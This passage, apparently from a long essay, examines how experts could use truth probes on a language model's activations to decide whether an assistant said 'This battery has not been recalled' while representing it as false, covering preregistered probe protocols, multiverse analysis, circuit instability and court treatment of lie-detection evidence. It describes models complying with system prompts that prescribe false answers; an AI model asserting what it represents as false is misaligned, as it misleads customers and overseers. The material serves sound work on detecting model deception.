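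The amount of detail in the plan seems to matter. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in economics. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking (steering an analysis towards a statistically significant result). Many registrations had too little detail to constrain the analysis. When researchers had also filed a full analysis plan, the statistics were consistent with less p-hacking.

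Kaplan and Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all registered in advance, 2 (8%) did.

Twelve of those 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, which is close to the rate before 2000. An expert who can choose among layers after seeing the scores has the same kind of freedom.

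Registration may not explain the whole drop. None of the earlier trials had registered in advance and all of the later ones had, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effect of anything else that changed around 2000. Among the other explanations Kaplan and Irvin consider, tougher comparison treatments don't account for the drop, because placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods (60% and 64%). They also mention that fewer effective heart drugs may have been in development, which is harder to rule out.

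Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the first studies to earn a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. They set aside 11 of 38 plans because the final version was hard to identify or the plan lacked basic details. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The remaining 24 had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed, and in 13 of them it concerned the statistical analysis. Later, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four manuscripts, 28% of its sample, had either no deviations or full disclosure.

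Many deviations are harmless. One team in Claesen and colleagues' sample had planned to recruit 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and said so. But a reader who sees only the badge can't tell a small recruiting error from a change of statistical model.

In the battery case, the closest equivalent of a Registered Report would be a plan that the opposing expert has reviewed, with a commitment to report the result whatever it is. A plan that one expert files alone is more like ordinary preregistration.

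### A protocol for the battery dispute

The protocol below assumes that the assistant runs on Llama-3.1-8B and that a high score means "false". The numbers are illustrative, and both sides would agree on them before anyone ran the disputed conversation.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the model represent "This battery has not been recalled" as false when it produced the sentence? |
| Model version | Record the hashes of the weights and tokenizer, the software version and the numerical precision. |
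| Exact text | Use the full logged conversation, including the system prompt and template tokens, up to the end of the sentence. Add nothing. |
| Claim span | Two people who have seen no scores mark the claim, and a third settles any disagreement. Attach the numbered list of tokens. |
| Layer | Test layers 13 to 24 on a selection set. Compute the AUROC on negated statements and on conflict cases, and keep the layer whose lower value is highest. Break ties in favour of the layer nearest 16. |
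| Pooling | None. Read the last token of the claim, which is the full stop. |
| Probe | Logistic regression with a stated penalty and random seed. Deposit w and b before running the disputed text. |
| Training data | Affirmative and negated statements about products, plus conflict cases. Deposit every statement and label. |
| Threshold | Upper: the score that 5% of true shop replies exceed. Lower: the score that 5% of false shop replies fall below. |
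| Validation gates | On 100 true and 100 false negated statements, and again on 100 true and 100 false conflict cases, require an AUROC of at least 0.90 and no more than 10 wrong verdicts in each hundred. |
| Verdict | "Represented as false" if the score is above the upper threshold and not below the lower one. "Represented as true" if it is below the lower threshold and not above the upper one. |
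| Undecided | Report "undecided" if the score meets neither condition or both. |
| Failed gate | Report "no finding", whatever the score. |
| Deviations | Log every change, with its date, its reason, who had seen what, and the result under the original rule. |

Conflict cases are replies to system prompts that prescribe a false answer. The model complies in some replies and tells the truth in others, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer can't separate the two groups.

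A reply labelled false is useful only if the model represents it as false, so the protocol could admit a product only if the model states its recall status correctly in at least nine out of ten neutral conversations. This test is an imperfect measure of what the model represents, and both experts would have to accept it.

Training, layer selection, threshold setting and the gates should each use statements about different products. Otherwise a probe could pass a gate because it was trained on statements about the same kettle. Using a separate set to select the layer also ensures that the gates test the chosen probe on new examples. The tie-break favours layer 16 because choosing the earliest of several tied layers can lead to the inverted band.

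The limit of 10 errors allows for chance. A probe with a true error rate of 5% on a group would make more than 10 errors in 100 only about 1% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 20% would stay within the limit less than 1% of the time. The AUROC condition is needed because a probe that called nearly everything undecided would make very few errors.

A score can meet both threshold conditions when the two groups lie far apart. If true replies score around 0 and false ones around 10, a score of 5 is too high for a true reply and too low for a false one. The sentence then resembles neither group, which is a good reason to withhold a verdict. "No finding", by contrast, means that the probe isn't fit to judge this kind of sentence.

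The customer's expert might want a third gate that uses statements about invented products to check that the probe doesn't give confident verdicts on things the model has never encountered. This would be sensible, but simple probes often fail such tests, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found with invented places, so adding the gate could leave the experts with no usable probe.

Even this much detail won't cover everything. The tokenizer might merge the full stop with a closing quotation mark, so that the token named in the plan doesn't exist. Before seeing any score, the experts could agree to read the merged token instead and record the change. If someone discovers a problem after seeing the score, the log should give the results both with and without the change. Van den Akker and colleagues reported both when they decided, after registering, to exclude one kind of hypothesis. They explained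 why, and the original analysis gave almost the same answer.

Several recent studies of language models show how to keep such records:

- *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels its analyses with categories such as preregistered, exploratory, pilot, or post hoc with the rule written down before running.
- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reads two fixed depths, the halfway point and the last layer, and lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including the failures.
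- *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reprints its four frozen protocols in full with their dated amendments, and software has checked the wording against the original files.

### Proposals for interpretability

Nobody currently enforces such standards in interpretability. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods prevented a direct comparison. The paper proposes an online platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and use what they learn to write and keep revising guidelines. The platform has no community of users yet.

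They also work through an invented audit in which researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that recognize heart attacks in short descriptions of patients. The auditors fix the model checkpoint, tokenizer, random seeds, hardware, code version and test set, then reproduce the main results on fresh examples. Afterward, they notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important parts make no difference or have the opposite effect. The auditors reject the central claim and ask for a new study with preregistered metrics.

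Reproducing a score doesn't validate it. In the battery case, an opposing expert could rerun the deposited code, get the same score, and still miss a badly chosen threshold.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, are concerned with claims about causes. They argue that a researcher who makes a causal claim should also disclose the assumptions it rests on, and they set out five requirements:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association.
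2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. Test each core assumption, show how sensitive the conclusion is to it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

"The model gave this answer despite detecting that it was false" is partly a causal claim, so it needs more support than an association such as "the activation at the full stop separates true from false statements". An expert might try to test the causal claim by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may never have used the information, or it may hold another copy elsewhere. Lin and Liu therefore want researchers to say that they are assuming the removal is complete.

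Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out these assumptions. Six discussed them partially and four not at all. Five treated a performance measure as support for a causal claim without separating the two. They picked the papers deliberately and one person did the coding, so the audit shows that this omission occurs but not how common it is.

They extended the check to 30 papers with two coders and again reported no such sections. This is weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which don't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed poorly on how much each paper disclosed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

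Barez and colleagues give standards specifically for probes. Researchers should report control-task baselines, results across layers instead of only the best one, and how stable the findings are across random seeds and data splits. They should also use the simplest adequate probe, test whether the information affects the model's behaviour, and distinguish the presence of information from its use. Barez and colleagues also warn against concluding that a property is absent because a probe has low accuracy. A failed gate in the battery case would therefore not be evidence that the model lacked a representation of the recall.

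Their wider framework for interpretability methods includes a formula for how much a result depends on the analyst's settings:

sensitivity = (highest result − lowest result) / average result

If three reasonable settings give AUROCs of 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, the sensitivity is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. An expert should also calculate a similar figure for the disputed sentence's own score, because settings with the same AUROC can still give different verdicts on that sentence.

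These standards would expose many weak probes, but none of the six requires researchers to choose the layer, token or threshold before seeing the result. A researcher could try forty probes, report one and still meet all six standards. Barez and colleagues' general evaluation protocol comes closer to requiring these choices in advance, since it begins by specifying the model, layers, behaviours and criteria for success. They concede that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis.

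### When the fixed protocol is wrong

A fixed protocol can give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose that in 2024, soon after Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12 of a small Llama model, a standards body had written a protocol specifying layer 12 and a probe trained on affirmative statements. Later work on negation showed that this probe would have been close to useless on negated statements such as "This battery has not been recalled". Every expert who followed the protocol would have got the same score, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation that the score was right.

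Deposited code can preserve mistakes in the same way. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent threshold discrepancy in published code. A standing protocol that used this code would have repeated the discrepancy in every case, even though the code's hash would have matched each time.

Letting an expert choose the specification freely may be worse than fixing it in advance, even if the fixed one is less accurate. An expert who can search 20 independent specifications, each wrong on 5% of statements, is far more likely to find a wrong verdict to report than one held to a single specification that is wrong on 15%. However, the fixed protocol's errors may all fall on one kind of sentence. If it gets every negated sentence wrong, its low average error rate doesn't help a customer who needs a verdict on a negated sentence.

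Validation gates deal with this directly. The layer-12 probe would have failed the test on negated statements, so the report would have read "no finding" instead of giving an unreliable verdict. But gates catch only the failures someone thought to test for. For example, Von Klinski and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe passed three such tests in one model and failed a fourth.

The protocol therefore needs revision as researchers discover new failures. Lan and colleagues consider the objections that it is too early for standards and that the field moves too fast for them. They reply that early drafts reveal where people disagree, and that general methods such as activation patching will last even as particular techniques are replaced. This is a fair defence of general guidelines, but it is less convincing for a protocol that names a layer and a probe type, since the case for layer 12 lasted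 only about two years.

Lan and colleagues want guidelines that the community can update at any time. But a party to a dispute over a sentence could then press for a helpful change while its case was pending, which would bring back the freedom the protocol was supposed to remove. Releasing dated versions on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, would avoid this. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, did something similar on a small scale. Its researchers froze six plans over about two weeks as they moved from one model to the next. They used lessons from earlier models to set the pass marks in later plans, but froze each plan before any held-out results existed for the model it covered.

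It is hard to decide a pending case when a new version shows that the old one was flawed. One compromise would be to apply new gates to old disputes but not new layers, probes or thresholds, so that a revision could cancel a verdict but never reverse it. This rule could still favor the company, because the customer has to prove the claim. Losing a verdict of "represented as false" could end the customer's case, while the company could often manage without a verdict of "represented as true".

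## Running every defensible analysis and reporting them all

An expert who fixes the protocol in advance can't choose it based on its result, but reports the verdict of only one specification. The layer or token rule may be one of several equally good options, and nobody learns what the others would have shown. In a multiverse analysis, the expert runs all of these options and reports every verdict.

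### How a multiverse analysis works

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, divide the method into four steps:

1. List every decision in the analysis that could have gone differently.
2. Find legitimate alternatives for each decision.
3. Combine the alternatives, and drop any combination that is implausible or invalid.
4. Run the analysis for every combination that remains.

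The method got its name in 2016 from a reanalysis of two surveys. The original researchers had reported that women's religious and political attitudes shifted with their fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The reanalysis varied five decisions about preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile. For the first survey, this gave 120 combinations after excluding 60 inconsistent ones. The original result on religiosity had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05.

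In the second survey, 49% of the combinations gave a significant result on social attitudes, but the breakdown by decision was more informative than this total. One answer option, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. The result was nearly always significant when the analysts counted these women as single, and never significant when they counted them as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the problem. Similarly, if the verdict on the battery sentence depended almost entirely on the token rule, the two experts could stop arguing about the other choices.

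Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman write in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that the method's original purpose was reflection and criticism. Gelman helped invent it. A multiverse shows what researchers could reasonably have reported, and it doesn't require a record of what they tried. The customer's expert could therefore run one on the company's probe without proving that the company's expert had tried forty probes and hidden the rest.

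### The specification curve

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduced a closely related method that adds a graph and a statistical test. One of its examples is a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names are deadlier, supposedly because people take them less seriously.

The first step is to list the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and are not redundant. If two specifications differ only in whether they use log(x + 1) or log(x + 1.1), only one goes on the list. In the hurricane example, five decisions (including which extreme storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name) gave 1,728 specifications.

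They then run the specifications and plot the estimates from smallest to largest. Marks below each point show which options produced it. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from about one death fewer to 12 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

The last step tests all the specifications together. The 1,704 that agree use largely the same storms, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement is weaker evidence than 1,704 independent results would be. To see how many significant results chance alone would produce, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms, which removes any link between names and deaths. They ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and repeated this 500 times. In 425 of the 500 shuffles, at least 37 specifications were significant, the number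 found in the real data, which gives a p-value of 0.85 for the whole set. The real data therefore contained no more significant results than chance would usually produce.

They also applied the test to an experiment that sent fictitious résumés to employers. All 90 specifications showed fewer replies to applicants with distinctively Black names, and 85 of them were statistically significant, which almost never happened in shuffled data. But agreement in direction among related analyses can be weak evidence. Here it had a p-value of 0.125 on its own, because all 90 specifications pointed the same way in about a quarter of the shuffles and the test counts ties as half.

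A probe expert could draw a similar curve for the battery sentence, with one point for each specification. The curve would show whether the dissenting probes' scores were far from their thresholds or close to them, which a count of verdicts doesn't show. However, raw scores from different probes have no common scale. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, require every specification in a multiverse to address the same target, or at least comparable ones, so that the results can share a scale. To put the probe scores on a common scale, an expert could convert each one to the share of known true shop replies that score lower on the same probe.

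### A multiverse of circuits

Nobody appears to have published a multiverse analysis of truth-probe verdicts on a disputed statement. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes, but they measured average performance on labelled datasets.

The closest test in interpretability concerns circuits. A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers search for a circuit by estimating how much each connection contributes to the behaviour and keeping the most important ones.

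In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether circuits are stable enough to use in the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. An analyst's account is of little use to a regulator if another competent analyst, using the same model and software, would file one that contradicts it.

The study used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and a task called indirect object identification. For example, the model should complete "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". Mahale preregistered a grid of seven choices and took every option from a published implementation.

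| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used in the search for a circuit | 7 |
| Way of disabling a connection | 7 |
| Way of altering the prompt for comparison | 4 |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Version of the prompt | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the test prompts | 5 |

Only five of the seven ways of disabling a connection use an altered prompt, so the choices of method and altered prompt give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. The full grid has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

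A fixed program then turned each circuit into one of nine standard claims about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed (spread over many components).

Mahale summarizes the results with two numbers. Let N be the number of specifications that produced a claim, and n_c the number that produced claim c. Then

modal share = (largest n_c) / N

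flip rate = 1 − [sum of n_c(n_c − 1) over all claims] / [N(N − 1)]

The modal share is the fraction of specifications that give the most common claim. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different claims. For example, if three specifications give claim A and one gives claim B, the modal share is 75%. Three of the six possible pairs give different claims, so the flip rate is 50%.

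In the circuit study, the flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share 41.1%.

| Claim | Specifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 3,107 | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 2,153 | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 657 | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 489 | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 477 | 6.3% |
| Four other claims | 678 | 9.0% |

The two most common claims contradict each other, since one places the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. Mahale had proposed three possible thresholds, 95%, 90% and 80%, for the modal share a claim needs to be fit to file. The most common claim falls far short of even 80%.

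Mahale tested one possible defence, that the circuits are interchangeable and merely described differently, by checking which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, which is almost exactly what chance would produce given their success rates (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). The median pair also shared only 4% of their connections.

### What fixing one choice achieves

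A regulator could require everyone to use the same option for one of the seven choices. To estimate the effect, Mahale calculated the flip rate only for pairs of specifications that shared that option. The flip rate was lowest for pairs that shared a metric, but it was still 59.4%. For each of the other six choices, it was at least 70%.

The metric would have been easy to overlook because it accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size, while the method of disabling connections, in combination with the method of altering the prompt, accounted for 78.8%. Standardizing whatever changed the circuits most would have left the claims almost as unstable as before. Similarly, standardizing the choice that accounts for the most variance in a truth probe's AUROC might do little to stabilize the verdict, because another choice might affect the verdict more.

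### Circuit size and random circuits

The 73.2% flip rate partly reflects differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. The analyst's other choices determine the size, which in turn affects the claim. When both circuits in a pair had the same number of connections, the flip rate was only 27.5%. When Mahale also removed size from the wording of the claim, so that it mentioned only layers, the rate was 27.1%. Both rates are still above the 20% limit set before the study.

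The 27.5% is an average of very different results. At 5,000 and 10,000 connections, all 2,692 specifications agreed. At each smaller size, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%.

Across all sizes, random circuits gave more stable claims than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%. This comparison is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model and can produce only one claim. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the random ones had a flip rate of 42.3%, against 27.5% for the discovered ones. The search therefore does find something, but not enough for two analysts to rely on getting the same answer.

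The largest circuits also affect which claim has the most support. The 2,692 specifications with these circuits almost certainly make up most of the 3,107 behind "early layers, distributed", because the other two claims about distributed circuits have only 489 and 90. Without them, about 68% of the remaining specifications would place the behaviour in the late layers, compared with 44% of the full set. Whether a majority favours late layers therefore depends on whether circuits containing nearly a third of all the connections belong in the analysis.

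Mahale used one small model and one task, and it isn't clear whether larger models would give a higher or lower flip rate. The preregistered plans include a second model, Pythia-160m, but Mahale had not run that test when the paper appeared in August 2026. One of the four metrics also produced 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%, because the threshold rejected very few of its circuits but most of those from the other three.

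These figures don't apply directly to truth probes. Probes can be validated on labelled statements, which has no equivalent for circuits, and this might make a multiverse of probes much more stable. The study's procedure is more useful than its figures. A battery expert could copy it by citing a source for every option, fixing the rule that turns results into verdicts, and reporting the modal share, the flip rate and the number of failed runs.

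### A thousand verdicts on the battery sentence

Suppose the experts agree on 10 layers, five token rules, four types of probe and five training sets. These give 10 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 specifications, which all use the same rule for setting the threshold. The counts below are invented.

Of the 1,000 probes, 130 fail validation. Of the other 870, 620 classify the sentence as false and 250 as true. The modal share is

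620 / 870 = 71.3%

and the flip rate is

1 − (620 × 619 + 250 × 249) / (870 × 869) = 41.0%

Two experts who each picked a validated specification at random would disagree about 41% of the time. The share of specifications that give the most common verdict is below Mahale's most lenient cutoff of 80%, so under that rule the experts would report "undecided", along with the counts.

The flip rate is much lower than the 73.2% for circuits, but both are about 82% of their ceilings. With k possible claims, the flip rate can't go much above 1 − 1/k, which is 88.9% for nine claims and 50% for two verdicts. Mahale also tried a cruder claim with two possible values, which had a modal share of 72.9% and a flip rate of 39.5%, so the invented battery figures are plausible.

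The 80% bar is a convention. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, point out that the inventors of multiverse analysis set no threshold above which a result counts as robust. With a 70% bar, the same counts would give the verdict "represented as false".

The experts should also break the verdicts down by choice. Suppose that the token rule makes the biggest difference:

| Token rule | "False" | "True" |
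|---|---|---|
| The word "recalled" | 149 | 25 |
| The full stop | 149 | 25 |
| Mean over the sentence | 149 | 25 |
| Maximum over the reply | 149 | 25 |
| Mean over the reply | 24 | 150 |
| Total | 620 | 250 |

The flip rate falls from 41.0% to 24.6% when both specifications in a pair use the same token rule. Most of the "true" verdicts come from specifications that average over the whole reply, which can dilute a strong signal in a short claim. The experts can now focus on the token rule and test it on labelled claims inside replies of similar length.

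### Who decides what is defensible

The customer's expert might argue that averaging over a 200-token reply is the wrong way to judge a seven-token claim. Excluding the specifications that do this leaves 696, of which 596 classify the sentence as false. The share giving the most common verdict rises to 85.6%, which is above the required minimum.

The company's expert might instead argue that the set should include more ways of averaging, and add three that omit the last one, two or three tokens of the reply. If each gives the same counts as the original average, there are now 700 "true" verdicts and 692 "false" ones. The majority verdict has changed from "false" to "true", although the new rules are nearly identical to an old one.

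Adding near-copies changes the shares only when they multiply one side's verdicts more than the other's. If the expert ran every specification with two almost identical regularization penalties, both counts would double and the modal share would stay the same. Simonsohn and colleagues' rule against redundant specifications would exclude the three new averages, but somebody still has to decide when two options are similar enough to be redundant. Scores on labelled statements can help with that decision. If two token rules give almost the same scores on hundreds of statements, they should not count as independent options.

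Whether to exclude a distinct method is harder to judge, and researchers have disagreed about it. As Rohrer and colleagues recount, Orben and Przybylski analysed three datasets on teenagers' well-being and concluded that any association with digital technology was small. Twenge and colleagues doubted some of their decisions, ran another specification curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association for girls when they looked specifically at social media. Part of the disagreement is about whether to study digital technology in general or social media in particular.

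A very large set of analyses is not necessarily a fair one. Linde, Sun and Chan describe a study in which Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science lack robustness. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were poorly justified, for instance because they violated the assumptions of the statistical method. The results became more stable once most of these were removed. An opposing expert can examine one analysis in detail but not billions, so a huge multiverse may get less scrutiny than a single probe would.

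The expert can therefore steer the result by choosing the set, just as an expert with a single probe can by choosing the layer. Linde, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this in *Making Uncertainty Visible* and recommend preregistering the set. Simonsohn and colleagues make a similar suggestion, and argue that preregistering one analysis when several are valid means committing blindly to one of several possible conclusions. In the battery case, both sides would agree on the list of options before anyone ran the disputed conversation, so neither could add three averages because the first count was disappointing.

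They would also need to agree on how to treat probes that fail validation. If the 130 rejected probes stay in the total, the share of "false" verdicts is 62.0% instead of 71.3%. Leaving them out is reasonable, since their verdicts aren't useful. But the report should state which options they came from, because validation might have removed nearly all the probes of one type.

### Weak analyses and equal weights

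Counting specifications gives each one equal weight. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that this can hide a good analysis among many bad ones. Suppose an analyst varies five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better in every case. Only one of the 32 combinations, about 3%, uses the better option for all five decisions. With three options per decision, the share is 0.4%.

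They demonstrated the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation had a known direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They first mechanically combined 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. Across these 1,216 specifications, the median effect was 0.01 and only 27% of the results were significant. Someone who trusted the median would have concluded that inflammation had no effect.

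Del Giudice and Gangestad then chose the options for principled reasons. For example, they preferred combined measures of inflammation because these are more reliable than single ones. The only real uncertainty left was whether fatigue is a consequence of depression or one of its causes, so they made a separate set of six specifications for each possibility. In the set with the correct assumption, all six effects were significant and between 0.14 and 0.16, which is close to what the imperfect measures could be expected to show. In the other set, the effects were between −0.04 and 0.01, and none was significant.

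The small sets are more informative than the large one. But the six specifications with the wrong assumption also agreed with each other, so agreement within a carefully chosen set doesn't show that its assumption is right. The researcher needed outside evidence about fatigue to decide between the sets.

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions into three types, which a probe expert could apply as follows:

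| Type of decision | What to do | Example for the battery sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equivalent for good reasons | Include them in one multiverse | Random seeds for training the same probe |
| One option is better for good reasons | Drop the worse one | Training on affirmative statements only, when the disputed sentence contains "not" |
| Nobody knows whether they are equivalent, or which is better | Report separate multiverses | A broad training mixture or a narrow set of product statements |

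This sorting also requires judgement, and an expert could call an inconvenient option inferior. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers must justify each classification with evidence or theory. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain decisions to be common, and point out that separate multiverses add work for the analyst and the reader. For the battery sentence, two uncertain choices with two options each would produce four separate multiverses, whose majorities might differ.

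Another response is to give better specifications more weight. Saraceno and Calcagnì's framework allows this, but someone has to choose the weights. With the counts above, the weighted share of "false" verdicts reaches 80% if each specification that averages over the reply gets about a third of the weight of the others. The customer's expert could probably argue for a third, but the company's expert could argue for a half, which would put the share at about 78%. Equal weights are no more neutral, because how much each method counts then depends on how many of its options are on the list.

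### Why 71% agreement is not a 71% probability

The modal share means that 71.3% of the 870 specifications classified the battery sentence as false, not that there is a 71.3% chance the model represented it as false. Rohrer and colleagues call this mistake the "illusion of probability", a term from a survey of multiverse graphs by Hall and colleagues. The specifications come from a list that people wrote, not from a random sample of a population of analyses in which the right answer is the most common, and many of them share training data, activations and errors. Adding three more averages to the list would have changed the share without changing the model.

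Hall and colleagues recommend treating any result that appears in a justified specification as possible, however rare it is. By this rule, the battery multiverse shows only that both verdicts are possible. This conclusion is safe but extreme, since a single "true" verdict among 870 would support it as well as 250 would. The rule also gives either side a reason to argue for including one eccentric probe.

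The experts could interpret the split better by using labelled statements, which can serve the same purpose as shuffled data does for a specification curve. They could run all 870 probes on 100 negated shop statements that the model represents as true and 100 that it represents as false, then count how often at least 620 probes classify a statement as false.

| Invented result | True statements with 620 or more "false" verdicts | False statements with 620 or more | Chance that such a statement is represented as false |
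|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 83% |
| B | 45 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 53% |

The last column assumes that true and false statements were equally likely to begin with. In case A, its value is 60/(60 + 12), or 83%, so a majority of this size is fairly good evidence. In case B, the probes often make the same error on true negated statements, and a majority of this size is hardly better than a coin toss. The modal share for the battery sentence is 71.3% in both cases.

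## How courts could limit selective probing by opposing experts

An expert working for one side has little reason to run every defensible probe and report all the verdicts. Someone else would have to require this, or at least find out which probes the expert ran but did not report. US courts have already faced a similar problem in a case about lie detection by brain scan.

### Three scans in *United States v. Semrau*

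Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors charged him with defrauding public health insurance programmes, partly by billing for costlier services than the psychiatrists had recorded. To support the defence that Semrau had acted in good faith, his lawyer contacted Steven Laken, whose company sold lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Laken planned two scans but ran three, as Judge Jane Stranch recounts in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012).

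| Scan | Date | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 December 2009 | Billing under a costlier code | Not deceptive |
| 2 | 30 December 2009 | Separate bills for a movement test | Deceptive |
| 3 | 12 January 2010 | The movement test again, with shorter questions | Not deceptive |

Laken said he set the second result aside because Semrau had complained of fatigue and because the method often classed truthful people as liars. In one study it had correctly classed only 6% of truthful people. Laken took this to mean that a "deceptive" result for someone who claims to be truthful is right only 6% of the time. A statistician who testified for the prosecution said that this was mathematically wrong. If the test classes all of 100 liars and 94 of 100 truthful people as deceptive, a "deceptive" result is right 100 times out of 194, or about 52%. That makes the result very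 weak evidence of lying, but it doesn't make it evidence of honesty.

The trial court excluded Laken's testimony, and the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the exclusion on two grounds. The first was Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires experts to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. Nobody had established error rates for lies with real consequences, and Semrau's tests differed from the published studies. He was 63, while the research subjects were 18 to 50, and none of the studies appeared to have re-scanned people after an unfavourable result. Stranch called the procedure a "best two out of three re-test" and warned that Laken's argument about false positives could justify re-testing anyone until they passed.

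The second ground was Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The prosecution had not known about the tests, so it could not submit questions or observe. The results also covered Semrau's answers as a whole, so Laken could not tell whether any particular answer was truthful.

It is hard to tell how much the third scan mattered. In the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010), Magistrate Judge Tu Pham wrote that Laken appeared to have violated his own protocol, and asked whether a fourth scan would have come out "deceptive" again. The first version of the report, quoted in Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, also listed the violation among the factors against the method. The amended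 version lists only the missing error rates and the lack of standards. The appeal court asked only whether the trial court had abused its discretion, so its ruling doesn't oblige another judge to exclude a test because an expert repeated it. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a Maryland judge had refused fMRI lie detection a month before that ruling because scientists did not generally accept it.

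A truth probe would avoid some of these objections. It gives a verdict on a single sentence, and an expert who reruns the logged conversation reads the activations that produced that sentence, whereas Laken's scans could show only what Semrau believed years after the billing. But selective re-testing is much easier with probes. Semrau had to travel to Massachusetts and spend about 16 minutes in the scanner each time, and Laken's report disclosed the failed scan. An expert can train and run forty probes in about a minute and keep no record.

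### Allegiance to the side that pays

Laken's company stood to gain if courts accepted its method, but experts can also unintentionally favour the side that hires them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with two common risk-assessment tools. The experts believed the case was real. Each met for about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who claimed to work for the prosecution in half the meetings and for the defence in the other half.

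Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave Psychopathy Checklist scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In research settings, two experts' scores for the same person fall within two points of each other 92% of the time. Murrie and colleagues compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert. In 29% of the pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error would produce in fewer than 3%. Across both tools, the difference between the two groups' averages reached 0.85 standard deviations.

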